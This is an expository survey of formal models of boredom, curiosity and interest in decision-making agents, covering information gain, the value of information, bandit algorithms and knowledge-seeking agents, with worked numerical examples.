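# Formal models of boredom and interest in decision-making agents

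## What a formal account of boredom and interest must explain

Boredom makes an agent leave what it is doing, and interest keeps it there or draws it elsewhere. Researchers in machine learning, decision theory and psychology have tried to state both as quantities that one could compute, at least in principle, from what an agent believes, what it values and how fast it learns, and then use to predict or prescribe when it moves on.

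In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) put learning programs in a toy world, a square grid of tiles. A program loses 1 point for walking over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. Some tiles are dispensers, which look just like empty tiles but give 100 points with a fixed probability at each step. With unlimited time, the best policy is to find the dispenser with the highest probability and stand on it for ever. If that probability is one half, the program collects an average of 50 points a step, however long it has been there.

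A person who had found the best dispenser would collect points for a few minutes and then stop playing, although the points kept coming at the same rate. Something other than the points must have changed. Perhaps the player has nothing left to learn, enjoys the hundredth payout less than the third, or has thought of something better to do. Any of these could be the quantity that makes the program stop, but they don't always change together. For example, people tire of some games before mastering them and keep playing others after they have. It is also possible that the program has no reason to stop, and that restlessness is a human trait rather than part of good decision-making.

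### The agent model

Most of the formulas share one picture of an agent. The agent and its environment take turns. At step t the agent takes an action aₜ and receives an observation oₜ, and the record of everything so far, hₜ = a₁o₁…aₜoₜ, is the history. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it spreads probability over a set of hypotheses. Its probabilities before an observation are its prior, and those after it are its posterior. Bayes' rule takes it from one to the other:

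posterior(ν) = prior(ν) × ν(o) / P(o)

Here ν(o) is the probability of the observation under hypothesis ν, and P(o) is the prior-weighted average of this probability over all hypotheses. A hypothesis that predicted the observation better than average gains weight.

A utility function u assigns a number to every history. A policy is a rule for choosing actions given the history, and its value is the expected sum of utilities, with later ones counting for less:

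V = E[u(h₁) + γu(h₂) + γ²u(h₃) + …]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, each step counts 1% less than the one before, and about 95% of the total weight falls on the first 300 steps, so an agent misses little by planning only 300 steps ahead, which is its effective horizon. Standing on the dispenser that gives a reward half the time is then worth 50/(1 − 0.99) = 5,000 points. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) has the same set-up but keeps utilities between 0 and 1. Aslanides and colleagues note that an optimal policy may not exist when utility has no upper bound, so some such limit matters.

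While the agent doesn't yet know the grid, it must choose between exploitation, which means using the dispenser it has found, and exploration, which means searching for one that pays 90 points a step. While it searches, it loses a point for each empty tile and misses the payouts it would have collected. An agent that never explores may stay permanently on a poor tile, but one that never stops exploring collects almost nothing.

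In the grid, as in most reinforcement learning (training by reward), the utility of a history is just the latest reward. Boredom is the reason to want a utility function of the whole history, which can take into account that the same thing also happened yesterday and the day before. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) allows any continuous utility function on histories for AIXI, a theoretical model of a maximally intelligent agent, and proves that an optimal policy still exists. It tentatively suggests that this wider class may also suit models of human cognition.

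With this freedom, one can write down a utility function for any bored person that gives 1 to exactly what that person did and 0 to everything else. The person then counts as a perfect maximiser, but the function explains nothing about boredom. A formula is informative only if it rules out some behaviour in advance, either by naming the features of a history that matter or by deriving the decision to leave from goals unrelated to boredom.

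### Entropy, surprise and information gain

Several of the formulas measure the information an agent gets from an observation, but similar terms refer to different quantities. A coin example can distinguish them. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and you think the two are equally likely. Your probability of heads on the next toss is then 3/4.

The surprise of an observation o is −log₂ P(o) bits, where P(o) is its probability. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.75, heads carries 0.415 bits of surprise and tails carries 2. *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* defines entropy as the surprise one should expect on average, which is 0.811 bits for this coin. In *Boredom and curiosity*, Seiler and Dan (2024) give the example of a message that repeats one letter twenty times, which has low entropy, and a message of twenty different letters, which has high entropy.

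Information gain concerns the beliefs and not the observation. It is the divergence of the posterior from the prior:

gain = Σ posterior(ν) × log₂[posterior(ν) / prior(ν)]

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and you flip it once. Tails proves the coin is fair, so your probability that it is fair rises from 1/2 to 1, and you gain 1 bit of information. Heads raises your probability that it is two-headed only from 1/2 to 2/3, and you gain 0.082 bits.

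*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* includes an identity that connects the two measures. Surprise equals information gain plus the posterior average of how surprising the observation would still have been to someone who knew the true hypothesis.

| Toss | Surprise | Information gain | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown coin, heads | 0.415 | 0.082 | 0.333 |
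| Unknown coin, tails | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin known to be fair, either side | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin known to be two-headed, heads | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row is the most important. If you know a coin is fair, every toss still surprises you by one bit, but you never learn anything. Noise is variation like this, which no amount of learning makes predictable. Aslanides and colleagues make the same distinction within the agent's predictions, separating uncertainty about which hypothesis is true from randomness within each hypothesis.

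The literature uses "surprise" for different quantities. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 definitions, some of which measure how improbable an observation is and others how much it changes beliefs. Itti and Baldi (2009), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, reserve the word for data that substantially change an observer's beliefs, however rare the data are. Using "surprise" only for improbability and "information gain" for change of belief avoids this ambiguity.

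Two variants of information gain also need care. Modirshanechi and colleagues take the divergence in the opposite direction, from prior to posterior. A single tails then yields an infinite gain, because it rules out the two-headed coin completely. Aslanides and colleagues instead define the gain as the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. Averaged over the possible observations, this equals the divergence of posterior from prior, but for a single run of data it need not. If someone is 90% sure that the coin is fair and then sees three heads in a row, her confidence drops to 53%. The divergence of posterior from prior is 0.65 bits, but the fall in entropy is minus 0.53 bits because she is less certain than before, even though most people would say that she had learned something.

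### Boredom, curiosity and interest

Psychologists have a fairly stable definition of boredom. *The Unengaged Mind* (Eastwood and colleagues, 2012) describes it as "the aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity". *On the Function of Boredom* (Bench and Lench, 2013) called this perhaps the most widely used definition, and *Boredom in Psychiatric Disorders* (August 2026) opens with a close paraphrase of it. *The Unengaged Mind* also defines boredom in terms of attention, saying that a bored person cannot focus on the thoughts or surroundings that a satisfying activity would require, notices this failure, and blames the environment for it.

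Wanting to do something else separates boredom from apathy, in which a person has given up on alternatives. A bored person is looking for them, but often without a particular one in mind. In *Boredom and Cognitive Engagement*, the philosopher Andreas Elpidorou calls the desire in boredom "thin", meaning that it pushes a person to do something else without indicating what.

To fit this definition, an agent model must represent both a push away from the current activity and being unable to act on it. Any quantity that lowers the value of staying can represent the push. The inability is harder to represent. An agent that maximises expected utility leaves when leaving is better and otherwise stays, and nothing in the model corresponds to the unpleasantness of being stuck in, say, a waiting room. A quantity labelled "boredom" in a formula therefore mostly describes the push, and it doesn't imply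 that the agent feels anything.

Curiosity is the disposition to seek information, whether or not the information serves some other goal. Seiler and Dan compare boredom to hunger, which almost any food will satisfy, and curiosity to appetite for a particular dish. On their account, boredom drives people to leave surroundings that yield little information, without directing them anywhere in particular, while curiosity directs them towards a specific gap in what they know. Interest is the attraction of a particular activity or piece of data for what it offers to learn or experience, so a curious person can still find nothing interesting in their surroundings.

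Behaviour alone does not always reveal which of these is at work. In *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task*, Seiler, Dan and colleagues (2022) had people choose repeatedly between two buttons. In one condition, the first button always showed the same picture, the second drew from a library of 449, and neither choice earned anything. Within a few dozen trials, about 80% of choices went to the varied button. A curious person might have chosen the same way, but average boredom ratings across the study rose from 35% before the task to 91% after it. Participants also rated the experience as unpleasant and unexciting, much as they rated imagined boredom and quite unlike imagined curiosity. The paper describes the entropy of the pictures a person has seen as a measure of information gain, but the two can differ, since a coin known to be fair has high entropy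 and yields no information gain.

### Eight cases

Formulas that agree about the varied button can disagree about the following cases, and people have fairly firm intuitions about most of them.

- An unchanging dark room. People find it boring within minutes unless they want to sleep, and would think it a poor place to spend a life, however safe.
- A screen of random noise, such as the "snow" on an untuned television. It startles a viewer who expected the news. After that people find it about as dull as the dark room, although no two frames are alike. Seiler and Dan cite evidence that highly random surroundings do bore people. Machine-learning researchers have met a relative of this case in programs that they reward for surprising observations, and *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) gives its usual name, the noisy TV problem.
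- A mastered task, such as noughts and crosses for an adult, or the dispenser. Most people tire of it. The judgement is softer here, since some people knit the same pattern for decades and do not seem to be missing anything.
- A task still being learned. This is interesting as long as the learner is getting somewhere. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026) describes curiosity as favouring challenges that a learner can master over trivial or overly complex ones, which matches what most teachers would say.
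- One level of a video game, replayed with recoloured pixels. Every image is new, and players say that it is the same level again. A measure of entropy does not settle which description to use. Seiler and Dan make the point with speech, which one can describe by its sounds or by its meaning.
- Breathing. People do it thousands of times a day with hardly any variation, and nobody complains of the repetition or thinks that a life would go better with less of it.
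- A food that is enjoyable again after months. Someone who eats the same curry every night for a fortnight stops enjoying it, and by the summer likes it as much as ever. The curry has not changed and the eater has learned nothing new about it.
- A dull task made duller by knowing of a better one. Filling envelopes is worse when friends are at the beach, even though the envelopes are the same. Economists would point to the opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up.

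### Three questions that a formula might answer

A formula that gets one of these cases "wrong" has not necessarily failed. That depends on what its author offers it for.

Someone who asks how an ideal agent should act takes the utility function as given and looks for the actions that maximize it. By this standard, the program on the dispenser is right to stay there, and human impatience is no evidence that it should leave. Aslanides and colleagues take this approach, presenting their algorithms as models of rational behaviour in general environments.

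A formula that describes how people act has to fit data such as the ratings and choices that Seiler and colleagues collected, and it can fit them perfectly even when the behaviour is foolish. Bench and Lench expect boredom to drive some people to high-stakes gambling, simply because it is a change. They also argue that boredom is useful overall, because it moves people away from goals that are no longer rewarding and towards opportunities they would otherwise miss. This claim about people depends on a claim about good decisions, and each needs separate support.

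Neither a proof of optimality nor a survey can settle what is worth wanting. A person might stand on the dispenser for fifty years, know all the alternatives, and be content. One may think that this person has lost nothing, or that the life is a waste whatever its score. Proving that the policy is optimal for a given utility function cannot resolve this disagreement, because the disagreement is about which utility function to have. A survey would show only how many people hold the second view.

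## Interest as the value of information for a decision

An agent that wants only points still has a reason to gather information, because what it learns may lead it to a better choice. Decision theorists call the expected benefit the value of information, which is the expected utility of deciding after an observation minus that of deciding without it. This formula for interest assumes the least, since the agent needs only the utility function it already has, with no separate preference for novelty or knowledge.

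Write E[u | a] for the expected utility of action a on the agent's present beliefs, and E[u | a, o] for its expected utility once the agent has seen observation o. Then

value of information = Σ P(o) × maxₐ E[u | a, o] − maxₐ E[u | a]

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, describe an investor choosing between a bond and a stock. The bond always yields 1. The stock yields 3 with probability 2/3 and −4 otherwise, an average of 2/3, so the investor buys the bond. An investor who knew the outcome in advance would buy the stock in the good case and the bond in the bad one, for an average of 7/3. Knowing the outcome is therefore worth 7/3 − 1 = 4/3.

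### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a three-page note proving that free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal Bayesian. The proof is short. Let a* be the action that the agent would choose without looking. After looking it can still choose a*, so its best action is then at least as good as a*, whatever it has seen. Averaging over the possible observations gives

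Σ P(o) × maxₐ E[u | a, o] ≥ Σ P(o) × E[u | a*, o] = E[u | a*]

The left side is the expected utility of looking first, and the right side is that of not looking. They are equal exactly when a* is still a best choice after every observation that could occur. Information therefore has value only if some possible result would change what the agent does.

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on less is equally correct relative to its own evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes several people who found the answer before Good. Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in an unpublished two-page note in the 1920s, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a version in 1931. Hosiasson compared two gamblers who bet repeatedly on the same kind of event,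 one of whom knows more about each case. Torsell illustrates this with a bag of red and blue coins that land heads half the time on average. Red coins land heads 80% of the time and blue ones 30%, so 40% of the coins must be red. A gambler who cannot see the colours wins half of all even bets, while one who can see them calls heads on red and tails on blue, and wins 74%. Hosiasson's argument relies on some assumptions about frequencies and covers only repeated bets of this sort, whereas Good's covers any decision.

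Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* sets out the theorem's conditions. The observation must not alter the thing observed, as it does in a film he recalls where Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. The agent must also expect to update correctly and act on the result. Ulysses expected the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks were harmless, so he was right to arrange not to hear it. Someone trying to give up gambling may be right to avoid learning tonight's odds for much the same reason.

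The theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good the news of performing them would be. Suppose a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she expected the agent to leave a visible thousand behind. An evidential agent would refuse a free look inside, because it expects that after looking it would take both the box and the thousand, whatever it saw, and taking both is evidence that the million is missing. Skyrms shows that the theorem holds for causal decision theories, which rank actions by what they bring about.

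Another limit relevant to interest is that Good's theorem only compares deciding now with looking once and then deciding. Skyrms points out that an agent that always accepted more free information before acting, and always had more available, would never act. In practice looking takes time and attention, so the agent should look only when the information is worth more than the time and attention it takes.

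This formula correctly assigns no interest to television snow, since no frame of it would change what a viewer does. It also assigns no interest to a video-game level with new colours, unless the colours affect how one should play.

### One trial of an unknown option

Suppose a safe option gives 0.8 points every round. An unknown option is equally likely to give 0.9 every round or 0.1 every round, and one trial reveals which. The unknown option gives 0.5 on average, so trying it once yields 0.3 less than the safe option in expectation. Half the time it turns out to give 0.9, and the agent gains 0.1 in each later round by staying with it. Otherwise the agent goes back to the safe option and gains nothing. The average gain is 0.05 per later round.

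With N rounds in all, the trial changes the expected total by

0.05 × (N − 1) − 0.3

The expected net gain from the trial is zero with seven rounds and positive with eight or more. With 100 rounds ahead, the agent expects to gain 4.65 points. If the agent has no last round but discounts the future by a factor γ, the later rounds have a total weight of γ/(1 − γ). The trial is then worthwhile when 0.05 × γ/(1 − γ) exceeds 0.3, that is, when γ is above 6/7, or about 0.857. Interest in this sense depends on both the option and the horizon. A visitor on the last night of a holiday has less reason to try a new restaurant than someone who has just moved to the town.

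The value of information also differs from information gain. If the unknown option instead paid either 0.7 or 0.1, a trial would still yield exactly one bit, but that bit would have no value for the decision because the agent would keep the safe 0.8 after either result.

After the trial, the value of information stays at zero. The agent knows the reward from both options and takes the better one in every remaining round, like the program standing on its dispenser. (Whether ideal exploration should end in such repetition depends partly on what is worth wanting.) So the formula explains why an agent stops exploring, but an agent that has lost interest in an option and has nothing left to learn still leaves it only if another option gives a greater reward. To the extent that boredom is a push away from the current activity, the value of information can produce it only through the attraction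 of alternatives that the agent does not yet understand.

### The Gittins index

One trial is enough in this example because the payoffs never vary. When payoffs are random, the agent has to keep weighing what it would learn from each option against the payoff it expects. Researchers call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines with levers, and call the options arms. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) notes that dynamic programming solves the Bayesian version exactly, but that the calculation is usually intractable. In 1979 John Gittins published a much simpler solution for agents that discount the future at a constant rate. The agent computes one number for each arm independently and plays the arm with the highest number.

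This number, the Gittins index, is the best average payoff that the arm can offer to someone who is free to abandon it at any time. *Tabular and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Gittins Index* (2024) defines it as expected discounted reward per expected unit of discounted time, under the best possible rule for when to stop:

index = max over stopping rules of E[discounted payoffs before stopping] / E[discounted rounds before stopping]

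For the option that yields 0.9 or 0.1, the best rule is to try it once and stay only if it yields 0.9. The agent then has an even chance of collecting 0.9 forever, worth 0.9/(1 − γ), or 0.1 once. The index is the expected discounted reward divided by the expected discounted number of rounds, which simplifies to (1 − 0.1γ)/(2 − γ).

| Discount factor γ | Expected payoff next round | Gittins index |
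|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 6/7 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

In *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017), an agent choosing between an uncertain option and a sure payoff should experiment with the uncertain option when its index is above the sure payoff and avoid it when the index is below. With a sure payoff of 0.8, the agent is indifferent at γ = 6/7, which matches the earlier calculation.

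The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes the index as combining an action's expected payoff with the value of the information from choosing it. In the table, the excess over 0.50 is the part due to information. An option certain to yield 0.5 would have an index of exactly 0.5 at every discount factor, so a patient agent prefers the uncertain option even though both have the same average payoff. It prefers the uncertain option because it can keep choosing it if the outcome is good and abandon it otherwise. Once the agent has tried the option, the index becomes 0.9 or 0.1, and no part of it is due to information.

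This solution applies only under narrow conditions. *Infomax strategies for an optimal balance between exploration and exploitation* (2016) notes that an optimal index exists only in the discounted version of the problem. The arms must also be independent, so that playing one gives no information about another. When *Reinforcement Learning* was published, nobody had found an equivalent for tasks with delayed rewards, such as the grid of dispensers.

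### Giving up while still wrong

An agent that explores optimally can settle permanently on the worse option. Rothschild (1974) brought this result into economics in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, which studies a firm that does not know the demand for its product. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* explains that, for such a firm, choosing a price is often analogous to choosing an arm of a bandit.

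A small change to the example shows how this happens. The unknown option now gives either 1 or nothing in each round, with a 90% chance of giving 1 if it is good and a 10% chance if it is bad. Good and bad are again equally likely, the safe option still gives 0.8, and γ is 0.9. Trying the unknown option is barely worthwhile. If the first trial gives nothing, the agent's probability that the option is good falls from 50% to 10%. Another trial would then give 0.18 on average, which is 0.62 less than the safe option. Even if that trial revealed for certain whether the option is good, the expected benefit would be only 0.1 × 0.1 × 9 = 0.09. The agent should therefore return to the safe option, and because choosing it gives no information about the other one, the agent never has a reason to switch back.

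Under the optimal policy, the agent quits as soon as its failures outnumber its successes. If the option is good, the agent has a 1/9 probability of permanently abandoning it, even though it is the better option and the agent has made no mistake in reasoning. When it quits, it correctly estimates a 10% chance that the option is good. Information about the option would still have some value, but not enough to justify another trial. A person who sees one bad opera and never goes again may be in this position, so losing interest is poor evidence that there was nothing more to find.

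According to Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit II*, an agent that discounts future rewards and chooses optimally among independent arms always has some probability of settling on an inferior one. A more patient agent tolerates more failures before it gives up on an arm, but a long enough run of bad luck will always make it give up. The result depends on discounting. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) cites a 1981 proof by Kelly that the corresponding rule without discounting leads to complete learning.

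The problem is worse in a group whose members each choose once, because none of them has later rounds in which to benefit from a trial. *How to incentivize self-interested agents to explore when they prefer to exploit?* (2024) describes two actions with fixed but unknown payoffs, where the first initially looks better. The first person takes it and reports the payoff. If that payoff is higher than people expect from the second action, everyone else takes the first action too, even if the second is better. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reports that such failures occur with positive probability in a wide variety of learning problems.

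### The upper confidence bound

Many algorithms avoid this trap by adding a bonus for options that they have rarely tried. UCB1, a standard one for payoffs between 0 and 1, gives each option the score

average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times that the algorithm has chosen this option. It then chooses the option with the highest score. The bonus is large for an option with few trials and shrinks as they accumulate, so the score is roughly the highest average payoff that is still plausible given the data. *Bandit Social Learning under Myopic Behavior* interprets the algorithm as extreme optimism, and notes that it achieves optimal bounds on regret, the shortfall compared with always playing the best arm.

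After 1,000 rounds, an option with an average payoff of 0.8 over 990 trials has a score of 0.92. An option with an average of 0.4 over the other 10 has a score of 1.58, so the algorithm tries it next. Because ln t keeps growing, the bonus of a neglected option eventually exceeds any fixed difference in averages. UCB1 therefore never stops trying any option, though it tries poor ones less and less often. If one option always gives 0.8 and the other always gives 0.1, it picks the worse one about 20 times in the first thousand rounds and about 55 times in the first million.

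An algorithm that has to do well whatever the payoffs turn out to be must keep checking arms that seem worse. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, in the long run, such an algorithm must choose an inferior arm at least ln t / D times in t rounds, where D is the divergence between the payoff distributions of that arm and the best one. For arms that pay out 50% and 80% of the time, this is about 62 choices of the worse arm in a million rounds.

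Of these methods, UCB1 produces behavior most like restlessness. The longer the agent stays with one option, the more attractive the others become, even if nothing about them has changed and the current one is as rewarding as ever. But the bonus is there in case the early trials were unlucky, and the current option gets no worse. An agent that already knew the rewards were constant would not need the bonus after trying each option once. People do get tired of things they understand perfectly well, such as a game they have mastered, and UCB1 is the wrong explanation for this kind of boredom.

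### Information without a particular decision

People are interested in many things that will never affect their decisions. Hardly anyone who reads about the colour of dinosaurs will ever have to act on it. For the same reason, it is often hard to assign a utility to the result of a scientific experiment.

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach decisions. The measure is the expected information gain, which is the average fall in the entropy of the scientist's beliefs. If a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, the entropy is 1 bit before the toss. Heads, with probability 3/4, leaves 0.918 bits, and tails leaves none, so the expected reduction is 0.311 bits.

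This seems to give the agent a second goal alongside utility, and some researchers do build agents whose only goal is information. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, showed that Lindley's measure is itself a value of information, for a particular kind of decision. Suppose the agent has to report a probability for every hypothesis, and its utility is the logarithm of the probability it reported for the true one. If its real beliefs are p and it reports q, its expected utility is

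Σ p(ν) × log₂ q(ν)

This is highest when q equals p, so the agent does best by reporting its beliefs honestly. Its expected utility is then minus the entropy of those beliefs, and an observation raises it by the expected fall in entropy. For the coin, the agent expects a score of −1 before the toss and −0.689 after it, and the difference is the same 0.311 bits.

Bernardo also showed that three conditions together require a logarithmic score. A later essay, also called *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, sets them out: honest reporting must be the only best policy, the score must depend only on the probability given to the truth, and it must vary smoothly. Any such score is a constant times the logarithm of that probability, plus a term that the report cannot affect. The constant works as a price for information. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* applies this to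 prediction markets, where someone who pays forecasters by a logarithmic rule is in effect buying information at a fixed rate per bit.

The weakest of the three conditions is that the score depends only on the probability assigned to the truth. Suppose a doctor considers a cold, influenza and pneumonia, and the patient has influenza. It may matter a good deal whether the doctor assigned the remaining probability to the cold or to pneumonia, but the logarithmic score ignores this.

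In *Changes in Utility as Information*, DeGroot showed that many other measures of information have the same kind of basis. For any decision, the best expected utility an agent can achieve is a convex function of its beliefs, meaning that the function's value at a mixture of two beliefs is at most the same mixture of its values at those beliefs. Conversely, every well-behaved convex function of beliefs is the best expected utility for some decision. If the agent has to estimate a number and loses the square of its error, its uncertainty is the variance. If it has to name the true hypothesis and gets 1 for being right, its uncertainty is the probability that its best guess is wrong.

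DeGroot also explains how an observation can be informative when it leaves the agent less certain. He compares the best decision under the new beliefs with the old decision, and evaluates both under the new beliefs:

information = maxₐ E[u | a, o] − E[u | a*, o]

This is never negative, because the old decision is still available. For the logarithmic score it equals the information gain. Consider again the person who is 90% sure that a coin is fair and then sees a run of heads. Three different decisions give three different amounts of information:

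| Data | Probability that the coin is fair | Logarithmic score (bits) | Squared error | Naming the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Four heads | 0.36 | 1.24 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

Someone who only has to guess whether the coin is fair gains nothing from the first three heads, because "fair" is still the better guess until the fourth. So even measures of pure curiosity depend on which question one wants to answer correctly.

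### Which measures correspond to a decision

Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, proved that a measure of belief change corresponds to a decision exactly when it meets three conditions. News that leaves beliefs unchanged must count as zero, news must never count as negative, and the expected total from two pieces of news must not depend on the order in which one reads them.

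No measure that obeys the usual rules of distance can meet the third condition. This excludes the straight-line distance between prior and posterior, though the square of that distance passes. The reversed divergence, from prior to posterior, which Modirshanechi and colleagues use, also fails. Frankel and Kamenica's test for smooth measures requires the second derivative with respect to the posterior to be independent of the prior, and the reversed divergence does not meet this requirement. If a designer rewards an agent with either straight-line distance or the reversed divergence, there is therefore no decision for which the reward measures the value of what the agent learns.

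Frankel and Kamenica also show how bits relate to ordinary choices. In some decisions, such as whether to take an umbrella, a person should act if the probability of an event is above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, news that moves the probability from 0.49 to 0.9 is worth 0.4 on their scale, while news that moves it from 0.51 to 0.9 is worth nothing, because the person would have taken the umbrella anyway. When there are only two hypotheses, every measure that meets the three conditions is a weighted sum over such decisions with different thresholds. Equal weights give the squared-error measure. Weights of 1/(r(1 − r)) for each threshold r, which become very large near 0 and 1, give information gain in bits.

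This suggests a practical reason for curiosity about things that are of no present use. An agent that does not know what it will have to decide later could value information across the whole range of thresholds, and its interest would look like a desire for knowledge for its own sake. However, this does not exactly match measuring information in bits, because the weights for bits add up to infinity and so no probability distribution over future thresholds produces them, although equal weights do correspond to one. There is also no decision with finite utilities whose expected loss from uncertainty is the entropy. Under a logarithmic score, an agent's loss grows without limit as the probability it gave to the truth approaches zero, and few real decisions carry unlimited losses.

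Bernardo's theorem identifies the utility function that an ideal agent would have if it sought information for its own sake. It does not show that an ideal agent should do so. Someone who doubts that knowledge is worth having apart from its uses can therefore accept the proof and reject the utility function.

### Facts that a reasoner could have deduced

All these measures assume an agent that sees every consequence of what it already knows. A mathematical proof gives such an agent no information, because the agent already assigned probability 1 to the conclusion. Halpern and Pass give the example of someone who is asked whether a large number is prime. A correct answer earns $1,000, a wrong one costs $1,000, and passing earns $1. An ideal reasoner knows the answer as soon as it sees the number, and would pay nothing to hear it. A person without a computer who thinks both answers are equally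 likely should pass, and hearing the answer is worth $999 to them.

In Halpern and Pass's decision-theoretic model, the agent chooses an algorithm. Utility depends on the algorithm's output and on the resources it uses, such as time. The agent may be unsure about both, so the model includes states of the world that are mathematically impossible, such as one in which a composite number is prime. The value of computational information is then the ordinary value of information, with algorithms in place of actions.

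One of their examples is a safe that contains a secret worth $1,000,000 and has a combination of 40 binary digits. The agent learns nothing about the secret from the first 20 digits, so a standard calculation over the possible secrets gives those digits a value of zero. But if the agent has time to try only 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, its chance of opening the safe without help is one in 2²⁰, and the attempt is worth about 95 cents. If it knows the first 20 digits, it is certain to open the safe.

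Reading evidence also requires effort. In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018), an agent has to guess a hidden bit from a series of noisy signals, and loses a little utility for each one it reads. After a certain number of signals, reading another would lose more utility than it would gain, so the agent ignores the rest. The paper uses this to explain why first impressions matter so much.

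Suppose that each signal is right 80% of the time, a correct guess earns a reward of 1, and reading a signal subtracts 0.03 from the reward. If the agent has to fix the number of signals in advance, its best choice is three, which make it right 89.6% of the time. The second signal is worth reading only because a third can follow. If the second agrees with the first, the guess stays the same, and if it disagrees, the two hypotheses are equally likely, so the agent has no reason to change its guess. An agent that looked just one signal ahead would therefore lose interest after the first. Similarly, a person who judges a new subject by what the next page offers may give up too early.

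Computational limits also explain why games of pure reasoning can be interesting. The rules of chess and of noughts and crosses determine the best move in every position, so an ideal reasoner who knew the rules would have nothing to learn from playing either game. A child can work out noughts and crosses in an afternoon and soon gets bored with it, but a grandmaster who has known the rules of chess for fifty years can still learn something from one game that helps them win the next.

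## Agents whose only goal is knowledge

Bernardo's result allows information gain to serve as a utility, so it could be an agent's only goal. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau described such agents in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). He started from AIXI, which assigns a probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, but depends on a "teacher" to set its rewards. A knowledge-seeking agent has the same sort of beliefs and plans ahead in the same way, but its utility depends only on its own learning, so nobody has to reward it.

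In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser 2013), Orseau says an agent that seeks only knowledge never has to choose between exploration and exploitation, because exploring is all it aims to do. Such an agent is a good test of whether information gain can represent interest, since nothing else influences where it goes or when it leaves.

### Three ways to reward learning

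Orseau and his co-authors proposed three utilities. P(o) is again the agent's average probability for an observation. In the form that Aslanides and colleagues used for their experiments, the utilities are

square: u = −P(o)

Shannon: u = −log₂ P(o)

Kullback–Leibler: u = information gain

The square and Shannon agents are named after their expected utilities, which are −Σ P(o)² and the Shannon entropy of the next observation, respectively. The Kullback–Leibler agent is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions.

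The square and Shannon utilities depend only on how improbable the observation was. They reward knowledge when nothing happens by chance, so that every hypothesis predicts each observation with certainty. An observation then eliminates some hypotheses and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. The remaining hypotheses had a total probability of P(o) before the observation, so the probability of each one grows by a factor of 1/P(o). The information gain is therefore log₂(1/P(o)), which equals the surprise of the observation.

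This equality fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent can toss a coin it knows is fair, roll a fair four-sided die, or press a switch. The agent has two equally likely hypotheses about the switch: it lights a red lamp, or it lights a green one.

| Action | Square | Shannon (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Roll the die | −0.25 | 2 | 0 |
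| Press the switch for the first time | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Press the switch again | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Without the die, a Shannon agent with ten steps left expects ten bits from either ten tosses or one press of the switch and nine tosses, so it has no reason to find out about the lamp. With the die, it rolls every time and never presses the switch. An agent that seeks information gain presses the switch once and then values every action at zero.

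One can also calculate the expected gain from the agent's predictions, without working out any posterior:

expected gain = Σ prior(ν) × divergence of ν's predictions from the agent's average prediction

Both hypotheses about the lamp give the coin even odds, so a toss provides no information about which hypothesis is right. For the switch, each hypothesis predicts a different colour with certainty, and the agent gives each colour a probability of one half, so trying the switch provides one bit. An information-seeking agent therefore goes where its hypotheses' predictions differ most. If it plans far enough ahead, it will cross a corridor it knows well to reach an unfamiliar room.

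*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a further advantage of the information-seeking agent. An ordinary Bayesian agent with a broad enough prior learns what its own behavior leads to, but it may never learn what would have happened had it acted otherwise. The information-seeking agent learns both, because it has a reason to try any untried action about which its hypotheses still disagree.

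### The noise trap

Aslanides and colleagues compared the three agents on a ten-by-ten grid with one dispenser, which paid out 75% of the time, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The agents' goals did not include points, but they could still observe each payout. In the first version, each agent knew the layout and the payout rate but not which tile held the dispenser. Once an agent found it, there was nothing left to learn. The agent still could not predict whether each payout would come, so staying there would give it an average of 0.811 bits of surprise per step indefinitely. The square and Shannon agents stayed at the dispenser, while the information-seeker wandered off.

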